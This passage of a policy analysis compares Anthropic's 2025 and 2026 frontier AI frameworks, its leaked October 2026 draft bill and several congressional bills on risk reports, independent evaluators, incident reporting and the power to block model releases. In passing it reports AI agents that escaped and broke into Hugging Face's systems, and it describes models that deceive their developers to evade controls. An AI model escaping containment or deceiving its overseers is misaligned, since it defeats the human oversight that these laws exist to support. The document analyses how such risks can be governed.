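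Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were all in the 2025 definition but are no longer on the list. Anthropic said it had chosen risks where the harm could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term, but it did not explain why chemical weapons didn't meet those criteria. The omission affects Fir, the invented company whose model gives detailed help with making a nerve agent. Nobody could have stopped Fir's release under the 2025 framework. The 2026 framework would let the government stop some releases, but an evaluator's warning about a nerve agent would probably not trigger that power.

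### What developers would have to report

Developers would still publish a safety framework and system cards. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to customers and any substantially riskier model they use internally. For each of the four risks, the report would describe what the models can do, which threats the company is tracking, and how much risk remains after its safeguards.

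Under Anthropic's standard, someone who reads only the public version of a report should reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone who has seen everything the company knows. This would limit redactions much more effectively than asking companies to justify each one. A company could remove the details of a dangerous experiment, but not if that made the model look safer than it was.

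A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a government agency within 15 days of discovering it. Anthropic's definition covers theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

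By this definition, a company might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the agents escaped and broke into the company's systems but nobody was hurt. The attack would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and OpenAI accepted that the deception had raised the risk of a catastrophe. The deadline is also fairly generous. New York requires reports within 72 hours, so if a federal law copied Anthropic's deadline and overrode New York's, companies would have five times as long.

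### The independent evaluators

Within six months of the law's passage, each covered developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. They would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to their questions.

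The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, covering whether the company's reasoning was sound, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator agreed with the company about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company had treated them. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that none promised outside evaluators this freedom.

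Anthropic recognised that a company might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators, license them, pay them from a common industry fund, or assign highly rated ones at random. These were only ideas for the government to explore, and without them a developer would choose its own evaluator. Under the proposal, Anthropic could still have declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September 2026, provided it had engaged another evaluator.

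The timing of the evaluations differs more from the aviation model. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Anthropic's framework requires regular evaluations but does not clearly require one to finish before a release. Suppose Alder publishes a risk report in January and releases a much more capable model in March. It would have to publish a system card in March, but an evaluator's full review might not come until after the July risk report, when people would already have been using the model for four months.

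### Security, penalties and public defences

Unlike the 2025 framework, the 2026 one has a section on security. Developers would need a security programme that covers weights, training equipment and internal processes, and that can withstand attacks by outsiders and dishonest employees. They would publish a general description of the programme and give the agency the details on request. They would also have to get hired testers or their own staff to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found.

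Anthropic also wanted channels for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone copies another company's model by training on its outputs without permission. Reporting these attacks helps safety, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects Anthropic's business.

Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic did not propose a rate, but at 1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $500 million, or 500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. A fine that large might deter an executive from skipping an expensive test.

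Employees and contractors could raise concerns through an anonymous internal channel, and they would be protected from retaliation if they reported concerns to the government in good faith. The channel would cover activities that pose serious risks to public safety as well as rule violations, which would help an engineer at Fir who had no legal violation to report.

Half of the framework is about society's defences and places no duties on developers. Anthropic asked governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, and fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each within seven days. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing show why this funding matters. These measures would also help against a model like GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and which American rules for developers may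 never cover.

### How the government could block a release

Anthropic was less definite about blocking models than about anything else. It said there should be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it offered legislators a range of options and said they could start with a light version. In its main option, a government agency could act in four situations:

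1. The company has not completed and published its system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from one of the listed dangers, even with the safeguards in place.

Only the last of these requires measuring how dangerous a model is. The others concern procedure, and an official could establish them from dates, contracts and correspondence. This largely addresses the worry that unreliable tests would keep harmless models off the market, because a company that skipped its evaluation would have little basis for objecting that the evaluation was unreliable.

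The agency could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the company had fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggested ways to stop officials from abusing the power. Legislators could require the agency to go to court, where it could seek a temporary order or a fast-tracked lawsuit if a catastrophe was imminent. They could let it act only on one of the four violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. They could also require it to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions quickly. An official who disliked a company's politics would then have trouble blocking its model without an evaluator's report or a clear procedural failure.

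### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| Subject | 2025 transparency framework | 2026 Advanced AI Framework | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Kept |
| False statements | Banned if about compliance | Also banned if about evaluations or disclosures | Widened |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; misaligned autonomy | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated R&D | Changed |
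| System cards | With each new model or substantial new capability | When a model is riskier or less well guarded than earlier ones | Changed |
| Risk reports | None | At least every six months | Added |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days | Added |
| Independent evaluation | None | Regular, by at least one evaluator | Added |
| Security programme | None | Required | Added |
| Whistleblowers | Company describes its own process | Anonymous channel and ban on retaliation | Strengthened |
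| Penalties | No amount given | Rise with revenue and repeated violations | Strengthened |
| Time to cure | 30 days | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Blocking a release | None | Several options | Added |

### The October 2026 draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico cited three people who knew about the effort, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

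The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

The Commerce Department would be in charge, but it would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model.

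Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The bill would override state rules on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place. It would displace the most important parts of the California, New York and Illinois acts, which Anthropic had supported.

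Even so, the draft asked for much more than Anthropic had in July 2025. It included compulsory outside evaluation and a narrow way to stop a release. If Anthropic had published it then, critics of the two-page framework would probably have called it a big improvement. By October 2026, they were comparing it with Anthropic's June proposal, existing state laws, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July.

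### The objections to the draft

In Transformer, Hashim gives the most detailed account of the criticism. One complaint was about the evaluators, who could certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A developer pays for the evaluation and would rather not receive bad news, so an evaluator known for toughness could easily lose business. The ban on payments that depend on the results would not prevent this, because a developer could hire someone else next time.

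The procedure for blocking a model drew the angriest response. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, since the danger would be the reason for the case, but only the developer's lawyers could point to an explicit instruction in the statute.

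Calvin also thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. The draft would create a narrow federal route to such restrictions, but it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Critics also objected that only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe enough, and the states could not step in. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This is the most persuasive of the objections, because Anthropic has argued since 2024 that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had recently said that AI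 might within a year be able to improve itself without human help.

Hashim credited the draft with good security provisions and thought it handled containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. But he thought it read as if Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

A less cynical explanation for the company's caution is its recent experience with the government. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without publicly explaining why. Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users, according to the Cato Institute. The government had also blacklisted the company earlier in the year. Anthropic therefore had good reason to want a judge to check the decisions of officials who could shut down its products.

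Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but still thought officials should be able to block a model first, with a quick challenge in court afterwards. The government had already shown that it could take a model offline, in what he called a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he thought a formal procedure would be better for everyone. He also pointed out that the evaluator a lab chose might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside that lab. If so, Commerce might not have the evidence to prove its case without relying on the evaluator.

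### Anthropic's defence and promise to revise the draft

Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the backlash put Anthropic on the defensive. Within days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, responded that congressional offices had wanted to know what the June ideas would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few of them.

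Cimino said that a national law should be stronger and broader than what the states could achieve separately, and that it should preempt state law only narrowly. He said the draft left room for state whistleblower laws and for people to sue developers under state common law. But he conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that Anthropic had to offer something to members of Congress who were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit further regulation.

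He defended the role of the courts by comparing the bill with laws on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals, which let officials ask a judge to act urgently. He wanted the standard of proof to be high enough to prevent abuse, but not so high that officials would never use the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible. He added that the workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the company. The comparison therefore supports a faster procedure more than a cautious one.

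Cimino said the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came directly from California law, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. They do come from California law, but California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about. A high threshold does much more harm when officials must prove in court that a disaster of that size is imminent before they can act.

On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and his team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document whose preemption wording was too broad. He described the document as less than a formal bill and said Anthropic's position had not changed. He also planned to take part in the company's state and federal lobbying himself.

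This is hard to reconcile with October, when Anthropic's spokesperson endorsed the bill as a statement of the June proposals. Amodei, the company's chief executive, may well not have read the bill. But Anthropic had been showing it to the people who write federal law, and they had no reason to think it went beyond what he wanted.

### Whether the draft matches the June framework

The draft follows the June framework in some respects. Going through a court was one of the safeguards Anthropic had suggested. The thresholds are not really new either, because the framework recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. Anthropic had also said that legislators could begin with a light power to block models and strengthen it later.

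But the draft adds conditions that were not in the June framework. The most important is that the government could block a model only if the risk was imminent. In June, Anthropic mentioned imminent risk only as a reason for the courts to move faster. Suppose an evaluator finds that Fir's next model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. That finding could be enough for the agency to act under the June framework, but under the draft Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, even if nobody knew whether anyone was planning an attack. A judge might accept that the danger begins as soon as the public can use the model, but Commerce could not be sure of that.

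The draft also nearly reverses the role of the evaluator. In June, Anthropic suggested that the agency should act on specific violations, including an evaluator's finding of serious danger, rather than on its own assessment of risk. In the draft, Commerce must produce its own assessment, and the evaluator's finding carries no special weight in court. Cimino described the aim as a court order "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", which is closer to the June framework than to the reported draft. The June approach would also have protected Anthropic from hostile officials without making it so hard to stop a dangerous model.

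Procedural failures also matter less in the draft. Under the June framework, the agency could seek a ban on further releases if a company skipped its evaluation or denied the evaluator access. Neither failure is among the draft's reported grounds for blocking a model. A company could therefore be better off denying its evaluator access than letting it find something that would have to be reported to Commerce within 72 hours.

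The draft's approach to preemption is inconsistent with the June framework. It would override state law on subjects close to those Anthropic had listed, but Anthropic had said Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. The draft does not meet that condition because it has no standards for evaluators and provides only a narrow power to block models. Congress could have followed the framework by passing light rules and leaving the states free to regulate, or by passing strict rules and overriding state law on the same subjects, but the draft combines light rules with preemption.

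Stopping state courts from suspending models also goes further than the June framework, in which Anthropic wanted to preserve claims under state law. Cimino said the draft preserved liability, so the hospital in the earlier example could probably still sue for damages. But a state attorney general who asked a judge to suspend a model because it might cause a catastrophe would probably fail. Damages are a poor substitute for such an order because they would be paid only after the catastrophe.

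Amodei's statement that Anthropic's position has not changed is therefore believable only if the company withdraws or substantially rewrites the draft. Cimino's promised changes would fix part of the preemption clause, but he said only that Anthropic would continue discussing the procedure for blocking a model.

### The request for slower progress

In September, while the draft was circulating, Amodei (2026) went further than the draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Cimino said these ideas were too new for the draft because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

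Amodei proposed principles for legislation in a second essay on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: requirements for assessing risk; testing and auditing; evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's; a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves; and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The June 2026 framework would give evaluators documents, access to models and answers to their questions, but evaluators inside the company would learn much more. A speed limit would be a new kind of rule, because neither the June framework nor the 2025 one would restrict how fast a company may develop its models.

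Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with him about a pause. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they doubt that any domestic law would be enough on its own. They want the United States to pause while it tries to negotiate an international agreement.

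## How far has Congress taken up the proposals?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier transparency law. Members of both parties had written bills that contain much of what Anthropic asked for in 2025, and the main ones add outside audits or a power to stop dangerous models. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

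### Compulsory and voluntary testing

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is much stricter than a disclosure requirement. It would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that refused would face steep daily fines, and the department would also plan a permanent system of federal oversight. The bill, which has not become law, is closer to the compulsory testing that Amodei recommended to the Senate in 2023 than to Anthropic's 2025 framework.

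Testing is voluntary under President Trump's executive order of early June 2026. The order asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic requested in 2025, because companies can decline to take part and the review does not by itself make anything public, though officials may learn about a model. Thirty days is also too short for a two-month laboratory trial like the one Elm promised, so reviewers would need quicker tests or the company's own results.

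The order was still a change for this White House. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Before that, he writes, the administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months.

On 12 June, less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Obernolte and three colleagues asked the department which legal powers it had used, what tests it had run and what its criteria were, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The government had asked companies to volunteer, then restricted two models through a process that members of Congress could not follow. A statute could replace both the voluntary approach and that process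 with a known procedure.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Much of it deals with jobs, education, cybersecurity and research. The part on frontier models contains most of what Anthropic requested in 2025, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The developer of each new frontier model would publish a report on its intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards.

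The draft went further than Anthropic's framework in protecting whistleblowers. It would ban retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, and someone fired in retaliation could get the job back with double back pay.

It also added a requirement that each large developer hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The evaluator would check whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

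One clause of the draft would protect evaluators from claims for losses caused by a model they audited. Without it, few firms might agree to audit a model that could do a billion dollars of damage. But the risk of a lawsuit also gives evaluators a reason to audit carefully, and under the draft a careless evaluator would mainly risk losing its licence.

In exchange, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. This would displace the three frontier laws and some unrelated ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that California would lose part of a law on watermarks and its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

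The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

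The House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition from industry and labour groups. Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

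### The FRONTIER Act

In late July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It is stricter than the June draft in several ways and preempts fewer state laws.

#### Who it would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one with a model above 10^26 operations that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A very large developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

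These tests would cover some companies that the state laws miss. Cedar, the invented foreign developer, spends $400 million a year on AI research, so it would count as large after three years. Birch, which spends $2 billion but has no revenue, would still be exempt. But the bill repeats the test on the first day of each month, so if Birch's first product earned more than $50 million in February, Birch would become a large developer on 1 March, ten months sooner than under the state laws.

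The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd, because the bill requires officials to consider more efficient algorithms when they review the thresholds, and such algorithms are a reason to lower the computing power threshold.

#### What developers would have to do

The bill fills several gaps in Anthropic's 2025 framework. Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so Fir's one-page promise of a yearly test might no longer be enough. An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. Every three months, the developer would send Commerce a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Companies could redact public documents but would have to give Commerce the full versions.

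The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident do not require harm. Loss of control is one of those three, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face even though nobody was hurt.

The penalties are also much higher than the states'. A developer could owe $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. If Elm skipped its promised trial and sold the model for four months, it could owe about $120 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would take less than 1 percent of its revenue.

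The ban on false statements, however, is narrower than California's. It covers only false statements a company knowingly makes in its report on a model, so a company that misled journalists about the same model would not violate it.

#### Evaluators and emergency orders

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The evaluator would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to get unfavorable findings softened before Commerce sees them. Commerce would have to revoke the evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the developer had ignored the evaluator's warning.

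The bill defines adequate measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable way to think about policy, but evaluators would find it hard to apply. They would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent evaluators could easily disagree. A very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would rule out a less useful one.

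Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would instead require Commerce to persuade a judge before it could stop anything.

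The emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another surprise like the June export controls less likely, but perhaps not impossible, because officials could still cite another reason.

The evaluations would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first evaluator in October, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029, three years after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

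#### Whistleblowers, state laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Under the bill, any member of the public could send Commerce a confidential report of a safety incident, but an engineer who did so would get no new protection from being fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the draft but gave whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. That criticism is slightly too strong, because whistleblowers could also send these confidential reports.

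The preemption clause covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave alone general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and could then sue developers under the federal act. The clause would take less power from the states than the June draft's, but it might be permanent. Trahan's office mentions no expiry date, while the June draft's clause would lapse after three years.

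Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, said the country needed a federal framework and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". Bullock considered the June draft the best federal proposal for frontier safety up to then, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption clause.

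In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The attack on Hugging Face had added some urgency. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models. On 16 September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on AI "before true catastrophes occur", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

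### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators were working on a different kind of law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that cited two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

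A duty of care would affect companies that a disclosure law cannot. Fir, for example, could breach that duty by having a weak policy, even though it described the policy honestly. But someone would have to decide afterwards how much care was enough, and frontier AI has few settled standards for judging a company.

The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz said they were discussing biological and nuclear threats. He had cancelled a committee session on AI planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was publicly raising concerns. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) still considered this bill the most likely to produce a law in 2026.

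The bill's text had not been published by mid-September, so it was impossible to say whether the bill included a published framework, system cards or whistleblower protections. The table compares what is known.

| | Anthropic's 2025 framework | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with federal minimum standards | Not reported |
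| Report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Companies with the main duties | About $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in R&D or capital spending (examples) | More than $500 million in revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with the most advanced models |
| Whistleblowers | Company describes its own process | Ban on retaliation | No new protection | Not reported |
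| Outside evaluation | None | Licensed evaluators | Yearly audits, and licensed evaluators for the largest companies | In dispute |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | No specific power | Emergency orders | Yes, but its extent is in dispute |

### Why agreement has been hard

Federal preemption of state law has caused more disagreement than whether companies should publish their safety policies, because the people who most want a federal law often want it for opposite reasons. Some companies and Republicans want one rule in place of many, while safety groups want rules that states would find hard to match. The obvious compromise is to trade strong federal duties for limited preemption, but each side can reasonably fear that only half of it would become law. Preemption also divides Republicans. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, rejected the preemption clause in the June draft outright.

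A related problem is how strict a federal bill should be. Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and the Senate negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have to block models. A bill lenient enough for the president to accept may be too weak to persuade Democrats to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act tries to solve this by imposing its strictest requirements only on the largest developers, but it would still let an official suspend a company's product before a court had ruled.

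Members of Congress also disagree about who should test the models. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, while Obernolte and Trahan chose federally licensed private evaluators. Klobuchar said any Senate deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. This is apparently the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology described as requiring CAISI to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of government testers would weaken the requirement. The plan also relies on private assessors and on developers' liability for severe harm, and it gives no general immunity to companies that follow the rules.

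The institute thought that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That is a good argument, because private evaluators with so few customers could face heavy pressure from them. But a government tester needs scarce and expensive staff, and it answers to officials whose priorities can change with an election. Licensed private evaluators avoid some of these problems, but the developers they judge would be paying them.

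### Did Anthropic influence the bills?

The House bills resemble Anthropic's 2025 framework, but there is little evidence that their sponsors borrowed from it. Much of the FRONTIER Act follows California's SB 53 more closely. Both use the same threshold for a catastrophe, require basic facts such as a model's release date and languages, and give developers 30 days to justify a material change to their own frameworks. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois.

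Anthropic supported both of those state laws, so it may have had some indirect influence. It also lobbied Congress openly. In a statement later in 2025, Amodei said he had proposed a national standard months earlier and was ready to work with both parties on it. But the contact over legislative text that Anthropic has confirmed was about its own draft bill, which became public almost three months after the FRONTIER Act.

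Common practice may explain much of the resemblance. CSIS found that modest state proposals that mirrored what companies already did had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. Anthropic and the legislators both started from safety frameworks that several companies had already published. The licensed evaluators also resemble the private regulators that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had proposed, but that does not show that the sponsors took the idea from them.

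### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate plan would have to reintroduce them. Committee leaders will also change, and Cantwell is in line to succeed Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. That would give her power over a bill whose earlier version worried her.

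The new majority will probably want stronger rules and less preemption, judging by how House Democrats received the June draft. Transformer wrote after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that preserved the state laws he wants Congress to preempt. Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto on their own. They can now decide which bills come to a vote, but any law passed before 2029 will probably need a compromise with Republicans on preemption.
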